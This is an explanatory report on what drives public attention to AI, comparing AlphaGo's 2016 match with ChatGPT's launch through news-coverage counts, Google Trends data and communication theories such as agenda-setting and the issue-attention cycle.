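# What moves public attention to AI: demonstrations of ability compared with human-like products

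## What public attention to AI means and what might move it

Public attention to artificial intelligence (AI) is how much people outside the field notice computer systems that do work associated with human thought. It tends to come in bursts, and very different events can cause them.

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played Lee Sedol in Seoul in a five-game match of Go, an ancient East Asian board game. Lee was a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won 4–1. The public could watch the program play but could not use it. According to The Jakarta Post's *Go-playing program AlphaGo defeats human champion 4-1* (2016), three major South Korean television networks carried the last game live, and Google put the audience in China for the first game at 60 million.

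On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put a chatbot, ChatGPT, on a public web page. Visitors could type a question and get a fluent answer for free. The launch involved no contest against an opponent and no broadcast. Some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. According to a press account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days.

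AlphaGo's win was a demonstration, a public display that an AI system can do something it could not do before. ChatGPT looks more like a personified product, one that presents itself as a conversational partner, with a voice, name or manner like a person's. If people respond to demonstrations, public attention to AI should roughly follow what AI can do. If they respond to how a product presents itself, attention may come years after the ability does, or when AI's abilities have barely changed.

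### Five measures of attention

"Attention" is a loose word for several quantities, and they do not have to move together:

- Awareness is the share of people who say they have heard or read about AI, and how much.
- News coverage is the number or share of published articles that mention AI.
- Search interest is searches for a term as a share of all searches in a place and period, scaled so that the highest point is 100.
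- Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when a survey asks about it.
- Priority is whether people name AI among the most important issues, unprompted or from a list.

A bookkeeper who sees a story about AI most days might tell a pollster that she has heard a lot about it, so her awareness is high. Asked whether AI worries her, she might think of her job and say yes, very much. But if the pollster then asks an open question about the most important problem facing the country, she might answer "rents" without thinking of AI at all. The pollster had mentioned AI in the question about worry, whereas in the open question she had to pick from everything that concerns her. A newspaper could truthfully report that she is alarmed about AI, even though a politician would be right to conclude that her vote does not depend on it.

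Search interest needs particular care because it is a relative number. Suppose searches for AI peak during a Go match, and that peak scores 100. If a later peak is ten times as high, the match drops to 10 on the redrawn chart, even though the number of searches in 2016 hasn't changed. AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?*, by Karim Jebari, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling, leaves China out of its search data because so few people there use Google. The most common record of search interest therefore misses the country where a reported 60 million people watched the match.

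Averages can also mislead, because a discussion can become more negative either when its participants change their minds or when more negative people join it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the turn towards criticism in Twitter posts about ChatGPT to the second cause, known as a composition effect.

### Three ideas from communication research

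Researchers were studying why issues rise and fall in public attention long before anyone applied the question to AI. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea of agenda-setting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election and published the result in 1972. They compared the issues voters thought most important with the issues that got the most news coverage, and the two lists matched closely. They claimed that coverage influences which subjects people think about, but may have much less influence on their opinions about those subjects.

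Later comparisons mostly agree. In an overview of this research, McCombs reports that the vast majority find a correlation of +0.50 or better between how the news and the public rank issues (+1 would be a perfect match). Across the 1960s, news magazine coverage had a correlation of +0.78 with answers to the polling firm Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. That question measures priority in the sense above.

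McCombs takes such figures as a sign of substantial influence, but a correlation alone cannot establish that. Editors may follow their readers' worries, and a riot or a recession can both fill the newspapers and frighten voters. The 1982 article *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* called the earlier evidence mixed and used experiments instead. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field widened its focus from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, meaning the particular sides of an issue that come to people's minds. For AI, the older question is whether coverage makes people think about AI at all, and the newer one is whether they then think of board games, chatbots or their jobs.

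Agenda-setting explains how attention passes from the news to the public but has little to say about how long it lasts. Anthony Downs took up that problem in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), an essay on American environmental politics from which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints long passages. Downs argued that most public "crises" reflect changes in real conditions less than they reflect a regular cycle of excitement and boredom. The cycle has five stages:

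1. A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when it does.
2. Often after some dramatic series of events, the public becomes alarmed, and at the same time confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that the arrangements behind the problem benefit a great many of them.
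4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some push the thought away because it threatens them, and others are simply bored. By then another issue is usually having its own moment of alarm.
5. The issue enters a long twilight with occasional revivals. The agencies and programmes that the excitement produced tend to survive it, and average attention stays higher than it was before the discovery.

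Downs thought this course was likely only for problems that hurt a minority of people, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting, or no longer are. He gave the city riots of the 1960s as an example of a problem that stopped being exciting. They held the public's interest for as long as television showed them every night.

AI only partly fits Downs's cycle. Downs was writing about existing harms, such as smog and poverty, whereas much of the worry about AI concerns things that have not happened. In his second stage, people are euphoric about solving the problem, but with AI, many are euphoric about the technology that others see as the problem. It is also not obvious that AI will stop being exciting, since each new product or feat can revive interest. The cycle gives a reason to expect attention to fall after each burst, but it is a poor guide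 to how far attention will fall.

A short burst of public attention can still have consequences. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared Downs's cycle with the United States government's record of creating and replacing its own organisations. This activity peaked either when public concern was highest or immediately afterwards.

Downs left the trigger vague ("some dramatic series of events"). Birkland studied triggers directly in *After Disaster* (1997), using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These are focusing events, sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. In a later paper, Birkland argued that John Kingdon, the political scientist whose account of focusing events he was revising, had defined the term too broadly, and that it should be reserved for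 sudden, unpredictable events. He also called his own earlier theory "rather mechanistic" because it had assumed that a disaster leads people to learn about the underlying problem.

Researchers who study technology have broadened the term "focusing event". Rauchfleisch and colleagues include staged events, such as product launches, and treat the release of ChatGPT as a focusing event for AI. The broader meaning, a sudden or staged event that draws wide attention to an issue at once, suits this subject better because the Seoul match was publicly scheduled in advance and OpenAI chose ChatGPT's release date. But unlike a Go match, an oil spill causes harm and creates an obvious demand to prevent another. The disasters Birkland studied are therefore no basis for assuming that a burst of attention to a game or a chatbot will turn into concern, let alone priority.

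### Four features of an event

Comparing AlphaGo with ChatGPT cannot settle whether demonstrations of ability or human-like products move public attention more, because neither is a pure example of its kind and the two events differ in too many ways at once. AlphaGo's match in Seoul demonstrated ability, but it was also a contest with a famous human being, and Google itself noted that people had widely billed it as "man vs. machine". ChatGPT was a personified product, but it was also free and open to the public, and it showed many of its visitors for the first time what a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage) could do.

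Four features of an event might affect public attention to AI. The event may reveal a new ability, the system may have a human-like manner, ordinary people may get hands-on access to it, and there may be a human opponent or victim whose defeat or injury gives people someone to follow in the story. The table classifies five events by these features, in date order.

| Event | New ability | Human-like manner | Hands-on access | Human opponent or victim |
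|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, October 2011 | In part: everyday spoken requests to a phone | Yes: a name, a voice, spoken replies | Yes, for buyers of a new iPhone | No |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Yes: beat one of the world's best Go players | No | No | Yes: Lee |
| GPT-3 programming interface, June 2020 | Yes: a large step up in generating text | No: "text in, text out" | Limited: on request | No |
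| DALL-E 2, April to November 2022 | Yes: pictures from a written description | No | Yes: by invitation at first, open to all from September | No |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Little for specialists, a great deal for most users | Yes: dialogue, though no face or voice | Yes: free, on a web page | No |

Apple (2011) announced Siri, its phone assistant, on 4 October 2011 and put it on sale ten days later in seven countries, on a phone that started at $199 with a contract. Apple invited customers to talk to Siri "as you would to a person" in promotional text that iClarified's *A Look at Siri Assistant for iPhone [Video]* (2011) reprinted. By any ordinary standard Siri was more personified than ChatGPT, because it spoke aloud, while ChatGPT only wrote and often reminded people that it was a language model, a habit that human raters had rewarded during its training.

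GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a strong demonstration of ability, but few people could try it themselves. The news report *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020) called it the most powerful language model ever, with 175 billion adjustable values compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor. OpenAI (2020) opened a programming interface that let other companies' software send text to GPT-3 and receive a continuation, but people had to ask for access. The same report described the company as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants.

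The row for ChatGPT needs the most defence, because whether an ability is new depends on who is looking. OpenAI (2022) disclosed on the day of release that ChatGPT was a version of a model from its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) reports interviews with four of the people who made it. Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available through the programming interface for almost a year. John Schulman added that their raw abilities on standard tests did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, and that ChatGPT was easier to access and use. Makers have reasons to be modest about a product they released as an experiment, but the training dates support their account. ChatGPT gave software developers a better package for a familiar thing, but for someone who had never used a language model,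 it was as much a demonstration as AlphaGo had been. Leike said "We don't know" when asked what had made it so popular.

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, complicates any explanation of public attention based on access alone. OpenAI first gave it to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then let in a thousand more a week. When the company dropped the waiting list in September 2022, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million users. In early November, *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million, who were making over 4 million images a day. Millions of people were therefore already trying a striking new system without a persona in the month ChatGPT appeared, but DALL-E 2 caused much less public discussion than ChatGPT did.

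Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest three likely but untested reasons for the difference. Writing is part of far more jobs than drawing is. People find it harder to tell machine-written text from human text than to tell generated pictures from human ones. And OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, which built the technology into widely used products, gave ChatGPT respectability and further publicity. The partnership may help explain why attention lasted, but it fits the initial surge less well, because Microsoft's own search chatbot arrived only in the new year, long after ChatGPT had passed its first million users. The point about jobs seems the most serious of the three, and it lies outside the four features. A system may attract attention because it is useful, or threatening, to many people at work.

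Sources also disagree about how far OpenAI staged the launch. Rauchfleisch and colleagues portray it as a carefully engineered spectacle, with coordinated announcements across blogs, news media and social platforms. Heaven reports that the company released ChatGPT "with zero fanfare", and according to an account that Willison quotes, employees, including some who worked on safety, did not know that the launch had happened. The testimony from inside the company is more specific, and it is consistent with the low bets. If it is right, OpenAI's publicity cannot explain much of the first week, and the open web page and the screenshots that users posted from it become a more likely explanation.

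The closest thing to a natural experiment came that same week. On Monday OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, a model in the GPT-3.5 series that reportedly handled more complex instructions and wrote better long passages. ChatGPT followed two days later. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022) covered both but gave most of its space to ChatGPT, which the reporter had immediately tried, asking it for songwriting advice. The two releases used closely related technology and came out almost together, so neither technology nor timing can explain much of the gap in their fame. ChatGPT was conversational, but it was also free and aimed at the general public, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

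To show that a single feature moved attention, evidence would have to separate it from the features it was bundled with. An experiment can do this by giving the same model to randomly chosen groups, with a human-like manner for some and a plain one for others, or by letting some people use it while others only watch. But an experiment cannot reproduce the scale of a real event, in which people also read about the system in the news and hear about it from their relatives. Records of real events capture that scale, and each explanation can be tested against the cases that should suit it best. If new ability is enough, GPT-3 should have caused a visible rise in attention in 2020. If a human-like manner is enough, Siri should have set people thinking about AI in 2011, and if access is enough, the rise of late 2022 should have begun with DALL-E. If a human opponent matters, attention in 2016 should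 have risen most where people follow Go, and AI Futures did find a jump in searches for AI in the countries that often searched for AlphaGo and none elsewhere. An explanation can fail its best case and still be partly right, because a human-like manner may have little effect until people can try the system, and access may have little effect until there is something to talk to. In that case no single feature explains the rise, and it is more useful to know which combinations are enough.

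## Counts of news coverage from Deep Blue to the chatbots

Newspapers keep dated archives, so news coverage has a longer record than most measures of attention, reaching back well before AlphaGo to the first famous contests between computers and people. In a coverage study, researchers choose a body of publications (the corpus), search it for words that mark an article as concerning AI, and count the matches by month or year. Many also code the tone of each article as hopeful or worried. A poor choice at any step can make coverage appear to jump when it didn't, or hide a real jump.

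### How a count can go wrong

The most obvious problem is that search terms can match unrelated text. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, accepted "AI" only in capitals to avoid matching the surname Ai and web addresses ending in ".ai". Shen also dropped "LLM" (large language model) because it can mean a law degree. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, searched for models by name, including Google's PaLM, and got articles that contained the word "palm", so they counted PaLM only where the article also named Google.

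A broad list of search terms changes what the count measures. The list in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) includes "self-driving car", "facial recognition" and "virtual reality", so a story about a self-driving car crash is counted even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Product names are even riskier in a before-and-after comparison. No article could mention ChatGPT before November 2022, so adding the name to a search can raise only the later counts.

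A news archive may list more articles for some periods than for others. For *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, Karanouh (2023) began by collecting headlines from Google News by hand. The site listed at most 20 articles a day for dates more than two months old, but about 150 for recent dates. A plot of those counts would have shown a sevenfold surge caused entirely by the website. Karanouh switched to a commercial news database.

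Trends in coverage also depend on whether one counts the articles that mention AI or measures their share of all articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes 50,000 articles in a year and 100 of them mention AI. Five years later its website carries 150,000 articles, many of them short agency reports, and 300 mention AI. The count has tripled, but the share is still 0.2%, so a reader who opens an article at random is no more likely to come across AI. If the paper had instead shrunk to 25,000 articles and 100 still mentioned AI, the count would be flat but the share would have doubled. Both measures count a front-page report and a passing mention equally.

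Tone is harder to measure than volume. Xian and colleagues used a program that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. It is right about 74% of the time on a standard test made up of tweets. Human readers are slower and more expensive, and they disagree with each other.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the longest of these records. Fast and Horvitz gathered every article that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated how closely each paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes or worries it expressed from a prepared list. Fast and Horvitz discarded the irrelevant paragraphs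 and calculated the remaining articles as a share of all those the newspaper published that year.

They also tested how much their own rules mattered by checking the workers' ticks against their own reading for worries about military uses of AI. When one worker's tick was enough, about a fifth of the flagged paragraphs did not really express the worry. When two workers had to agree, every flagged paragraph was correct, but about 40% of the genuine ones were lost. They chose to require only one tick, so their figures for particular worries are probably somewhat too high.

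AI's share of articles fell from 1987, at the start of an "AI winter" (a period when disappointed investors and funders withdrew), and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise sharply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but note that the rise followed a revival of neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, on the long-term future of their field.

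Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, so a regular reader would have seen many more pessimistic articles about AI than before, though the balance changed little. Particular worries grew faster than AI coverage as a whole. The share of AI articles mentioning the fear that people will lose control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s. This figure is based on little data, since the whole corpus contains only 231 mentions of the fear and a few articles can change a year's result. But when Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit comments about AI, they found a similar rise between 2010 and 2015.

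### Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Fast and Horvitz report no jump in New York Times coverage of AI that year, and the late 1990s do not stand out either. The sustained rise started in 2009, which suggests that a great demonstration is not enough to lift coverage for good.

The Deep Blue match seems to have changed what people wrote about when they wrote about AI, without much changing how often they did. Fast and Horvitz looked for the subject keywords that appeared on AI articles unusually often in each five-year period, and chess was among the strongest for 1995 to 1999. The list included space weapons in the late 1980s, and driverless vehicles and "doomsday" in 2010 to 2015. In agenda-setting terms, the match changed an attribute of the issue more than the issue's prominence. However, yearly figures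 could hide a burst of coverage that lasted only a few weeks.

Watson, another IBM system, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. News coverage in the years around that contest and AlphaGo's is easier to follow in Chuan, Tsai and Cho's *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019). They searched five American papers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018 and found 2,485 articles, most of them in the New York Times. They sampled 399 of these, taking more from years with more articles. The number sampled from each year is therefore a rough index of that year's coverage, with each sampled article representing about six.

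| Year | Articles in the sample | Contest that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4 | |
| 2010 | 6 | |
| 2011 | 6 | Watson on *Jeopardy!* |
| 2012 | 9 | |
| 2013 | 8 | |
| 2014 | 10 | |
| 2015 | 24 | |
| 2016 | 67 | AlphaGo against Lee Sedol |
| 2017 | 123 | |
| 2018 (to 16 September) | 142 | |

The count for Watson's year looks the same as the count for the year before. The sample is too small for a difference of one or two articles to mean anything, but a doubling would have been visible. Later coverage of Watson was mostly about medicine, since IBM turned the system towards helping doctors with diagnoses. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2013 article on that work as an example of growing hopes for AI in healthcare.

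The rise began before AlphaGo. Fast and Horvitz date it to late 2009, and in the five-paper sample coverage more than doubled in 2015, the year before the Seoul match. AlphaGo may still have added to it, since coverage nearly tripled in 2016, the steepest yearly increase in the table. But the most common main topic that year was business and the economy, with 28 of the 67 articles, and it remained the most common in 2017, when coverage nearly doubled again. That pattern suggests that corporate investment in AI contributed more than the match did. The New York Times series ends less than three months after the match, too early to settle the question.

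### ChatGPT and the stories that followed

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews earlier counts of news coverage and places the main increase around 2014 to 2016. It also cites a study of American and British outlets in which reporting on AI declined after 2018. ChatGPT may therefore have revived coverage that was declining in at least some of the press.

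Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the release with the six months after it. They used 18 of the most visited subscription-free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, whereas most earlier researchers had relied on the New York Times and similar papers. After they removed duplicates and pages that mentioned AI only outside the article itself, 5,846 articles about AI remained. The monthly average rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it, which is a little over six times as many, although they report a tenfold rise in their abstract.

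Growth in AI coverage varied widely by outlet. Forbes already had the most, and its coverage still grew more than sixfold, while BuzzFeed's only about tripled. Fox News had published almost nothing on AI, and about 99% of its articles in the corpus came after ChatGPT's release. At most outlets, between half and three quarters of the later articles named ChatGPT. Even if three quarters of all the later articles had named it, about 210 a month would not have, still well above the old average of 132. ChatGPT drew reporters to AI in general, including at popular outlets that had mostly ignored it.

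Some of the jump could come from the method. The researchers found their articles through Google searches, and they report signs that Google favours recent pages, which would inflate the counts for later months. They doubt that this seriously distorts the result, and it seems unlikely to explain a sixfold rise on its own.

Karanouh's collection of headlines about AI and ChatGPT from 100 popular news sources has 748 from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's launch, and 2,716 from February 2023. This delay suggests that the launch did not set off all the attention by itself. Xian and colleagues found a similar delay in a much larger corpus, where articles on companies' AI technology spiked in the weeks beginning 12 and 19 February. Google had introduced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft had launched a new version of its search engine Bing the next day. By then the story had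 become a race between very large companies, which reporters would have had reason to cover even if the chatbots had not had a human-like manner.

The content of the coverage also changed. Ryazanov and colleagues used a program that labels the situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, and identifies who is giving it and what it is about. After ChatGPT's release, sentences about AI more often contained quotations and people in positions of power. Articles with at least one phrase related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% of the total, and the share of labels for warnings roughly tripled. Two annotators then read samples of sentences that contained danger-related language. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the sentences from before the release and 64% of those from after it. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Part of the increase came from specific abuses,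 such as fraud and cheating in exams, and part from threats too vague for either annotator to identify.

About 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, an old worry, both before and after the release. The term means roughly a system that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. The number of these articles rose from 15 to 100, so an ordinary reader would have been several times more likely to come across the idea, though someone who read only AI news would have noticed no difference.

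Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused these changes in language. In the same six months, rival chatbots also appeared, OpenAI released a stronger model, and AI researchers issued public warnings.

### What the world's press wrote about

Xian and colleagues collected 24,827 English-language articles on language models, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. The largest group, 4,798 articles, covered companies developing the technology, followed by regulation and security (4,031), business uses (3,177) and education (2,710). Articles about companies developing the technology made up 38% of India's coverage, while regulation and security was the leading topic in Canada (35%) and the United Kingdom (31%), and business was the leading topic in the United States (21%).

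The American result is somewhat suspect because more than 3,000 of the articles, about one in eight, came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' own press releases. A company can issue a press release about a new AI product for retailers without any editor deciding that the public would care. The press releases probably also make the tone more positive. The program rated 66% of articles as neutral and 28% as positive. Xian and colleagues suggest that press releases are one reason local and specialised American outlets scored as more positive than national ones.

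Studies disagree about the overall tone of AI coverage. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 published studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and took an economic angle. But University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found the reporting more critical than earlier accounts had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, also found a cautious tone, though it was more positive when only developers or vendors were discussing their own tools. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the studies measure tone. A program that scores emotional wording may rate a sober report of an alarming claim as neutral, whereas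 an annotator looking for mentions of danger would count it.

### Coverage after the first surge

Shen's count of Wall Street Journal articles, which runs to the end of 2025, shows little sign of the fall in coverage expected under Downs's cycle once the novelty wore off. It covers 387,051 articles over ten years and picks out those containing both a term for AI and a word for risk or uncertainty. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match, to 7.70% in 2025. The increase was particularly sharp after 2022.

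The data come from one business newspaper, and the filter is loose. A report on chip makers in an uncertain market could pass it without mentioning any danger from AI. Shen used software to sort the articles into 18 themes and then read the 20 most typical in each. In four of the themes, three or fewer of the 20 discussed any harm from AI. The 7.70% figure is therefore too high as a measure of reporting on AI risk, but there is no obvious reason why a loose filter alone would produce a 25-fold rise.

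Company products still account for much of the coverage. Carma, a commercial media-analysis firm, reports in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) that ChatGPT appeared in 36% of 12,000 articles about AI from 2025, and the Chinese model DeepSeek in 19%. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor interviewed in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, attributes coverage to the constant supply of new models and features, and complains that reporters seldom go back to check whether a product worked.

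Governments also produce peaks in coverage. Shen matched the themes to a standard list of AI harms and obtained a daily series labelled "misinformation". The articles behind its highest points were mostly about the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. So once AI is an established subject, politics can generate bursts of coverage without a demonstration or a product launch.

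### Human-like language in the news

Journalists can give a system a human-like manner that its makers did not. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built a measure of this. They take a sentence about a system, blank out the system's name and ask a language model which pronoun belongs in the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio:

A = ln (probability of "he", "she" and similar words ÷ probability of "it" and similar words)

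In "___ struggled to answer the question", for example, the model might give the human pronouns a probability of 0.6 and the non-human ones 0.2, for a ratio of 3 and a score of about 1.1. A score of zero means both kinds are equally likely. In a random sample of sentences about technical systems, the average score was −3.28, or odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of "it".

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 summaries of research papers in computer science and statistics, and to 13,719 news headlines citing such papers. The headlines scored as more human-like than the summaries. Between 2007 and 2023, scores rose for the summaries but showed no statistically significant rise for the headlines, even as chatbots arrived. However, the headlines all concerned published research, and the measure covered general words such as "system" and "model", so the results are weak evidence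 about reporting on ChatGPT itself.

The verbs most typical of high-scoring headlines included "say", "fool" and "beat". "Beat" matters for comparing AlphaGo with ChatGPT because a report that a program beat a champion treats the program as a player, even when it has no voice or persona. Newspapers may have partly personified AlphaGo in describing what it did.

Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the share of sentences about AI that cast it as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22% to 2.33%, although their number rose from 190 to 1,011. Many of the earlier sentences repeated one cliché about image generators, in which a site shows what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 70. Phrases such as "AI said" became more common in the later months. The two annotators, one trained in computer science and the other in social science, agreed on only about 60% to 65% of these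 sentences, so the finer distinctions are uncertain.

Newer work also finds that the news describes AI in human terms less often than the public argument about such language suggests. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) examined 18,032 articles from 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Descriptions of AI as having a mind were present but not dominant, and varied more between outlets than between regions. News From The States reports that Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University were surprised to find that news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even "learns", read in context, did not always treat the system as a person. If the human-like manner of chatbots drew people's attention, it probably did so mainly through the products themselves, and less through the wording of the news.

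### Editors and their readers

Fast and Horvitz treat the amount of coverage as a stand-in for public interest. But as with McCombs's correlations, editors may be following their readers. Ryazanov and colleagues found that articles about AI rose in the same pattern as Google searches, which doesn't show whether the public was following the press or the press was following the public. The similar trends on Reddit don't settle this either, since people who post there also read the news. Journalists also follow each other. Charlie Warzel, who covers technology for The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow that reporters swarm around a subject because everyone in their social media feeds seems to be discussing it.

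In some cases, the order of events helps a little in telling whether the press or the public paid attention first. Newsrooms could prepare for the scheduled AlphaGo match and bring it to people who had never heard of the program. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, when the number of headlines was still far below its February level, so a good part of the public seems to have noticed it before most of the press did. A monthly count of articles does not record what those people were doing in the meantime.

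## Search and social media records of game matches and product launches

Search engines and social networks record what people type each day, so their data can show short bursts of attention that a monthly count of articles would hide. These data also reflect the public's attention more directly than newspaper coverage does, though they cover only people who search or post. Most research on AI that uses such data relies on Twitter (now X) or Google Trends, which charts how often people search Google for a term.

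### How Google Trends produces its scores

Google Trends gives only relative scores, which Google calculates from a sample of all searches. Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends* has an exercise in which a longer time range moves the 100 to a new date. For a weekly chart the calculation is:

score = 100 × (the term's share of searches that week ÷ its highest weekly share on the chart)

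The service then rounds to a whole number, so a large later peak can make an earlier one disappear from the results. In the invented example below, searches for AI triple in the week of a Go match and reach a peak 250 times higher years later.

| Week | Searches for AI per 100,000 searches | Score on a chart ending in 2016 | Score on a chart with the later peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week in 2016 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
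| Week of the match | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| Week of the later peak | 1,500 | not on the chart | 100 |

Someone who saw only the second chart would conclude that the match had no effect. *Google Trends is misleading you* describes a real case in which a spike in searches for Facebook on 4 October 2021 pushed the values for every other day in the period close to zero, where rounding distorts them most. The simplest remedy is to end the chart before the later peak. Another is to plot the term beside a familiar topic, and Google suggests foods, celebrities or the weather.

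Very low scores are also unreliable because Google shows rarely searched terms as 0 and adds random noise to protect privacy. When few people are searching, that noise can look like a spike.

Comparisons between countries also use shares, so a small country can outrank a large one that made far more searches. Santonen and Kaivo-oja (2024), in *Global Interest in Artificial Intelligence*, ranked regions by their searches for 17 AI terms. Only 80 of the 250 regions that Google Trends recognises scored above zero, and Ethiopia, Nepal and Sri Lanka ranked above many richer countries. China is in their top 30, but its score covers only the small minority there who use Google, so it doesn't represent the Chinese public.

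The choice of search term matters as much as the scale. In South Korea, "AI" is also the usual abbreviation for avian influenza, so a bird flu outbreak could look like a rise in interest in artificial intelligence. The words people use for AI can also change. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled while searches for "AI" were falling. Cawley describes "super intelligence" as President Trump's new name for AI, so some of the apparent loss of interest may come from people switching terms.

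Google warns that a spike in searches shows only that many people searched for something "for some unspecified reason". People often search for a product's name just to reach its website. Nobody could use AlphaGo, so searches for it had to come from curiosity. Comparisons of search interest therefore favour products over events that people could only watch, and the bias grows as people start using the product every day.

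Searches may be a poor guide to public awareness of AI as surveys measure it. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) combines American searches for 20 AI terms into one index and compares it with the share of people who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI. The correlation is 0.57, but it rests on three points in time. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about six times in ten, so the result is almost no evidence that searches follow awareness.

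### AlphaGo and searches for AI

In 2019, AI Futures published a study of AlphaGo by Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling. They noticed that four of the five places with the most search interest in AI over the previous year were in East Asia, and that Japan came seventh. They suspected that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol was the cause, since Go has deep cultural roots across the region. They divided countries by whether "AlphaGo" had been a common search, and compared searches for AI in the two groups over time.

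The logic is a difference between two differences:

effect of the match = (change in AI searches where people searched for AlphaGo) − (change in AI searches elsewhere)

Suppose the average score rose from 20 to 50 in the first group and from 18 to 21 in the second. The first group gained 30 points, but 3 of those may reflect something that raised interest in AI everywhere, such as a new film about robots, so the estimated effect of the match is 27 points. In the real data, AI searches spiked at the time of the match in the first group but not in the second. Searches for machine learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, followed similar trends.

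The weakest part of the design is how it sorts countries. AI Futures describes the first group as having a high interest in Go, but measures that interest by searches for AlphaGo, which are a result of the match. Wherever the match made news, people would have searched for both "AlphaGo" and "AI", whether or not anyone there played Go. The comparison therefore shows that AI searches rose where people noticed the match, but not that they noticed it because of a Go tradition. A better test would sort countries by something fixed before 2016, such as the number of Go players.

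The size of the effect is also uncertain. AI Futures presents the result as a graph with a line for each country and group averages, without an estimate of the effect or a margin of error. If each country's line is scaled to its own highest point, a jump of 30 points can represent very different amounts of searching in different countries.

Another cause of the spike would have to have affected the same countries in the same week, so one is hard to find. The evidence that the match explains why East Asia still led the ranking three years later is much weaker. A short spike in March 2016 can't establish that, and people in a region with large electronics industries might have searched heavily for AI anyway.

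Outside the region, some people seem to have treated the match as news about a board game. Google reported that American searches for Go rules and Go boards spiked during the match. If the United States was in AI Futures' second group, Americans looked up the game but not the technology.

According to Google's own account of the match, the hashtag "Man vs. Machine Go Showdown" drew 200 million page views on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. This figure is the nearest substitute for search data from China, but it includes repeat visits and doesn't measure how many visitors went on to read about AI.

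### South Korea's "AlphaGo shock"

South Koreans called the effect of the match the "AlphaGo shock". Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, calls it the first time all of Korean society witnessed the power of AI. The South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cites a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI, and a newspaper's Go correspondent who said the mood one night was very gloomy and many people drank. Sales of Go boards also surged in Korea, according to Google.

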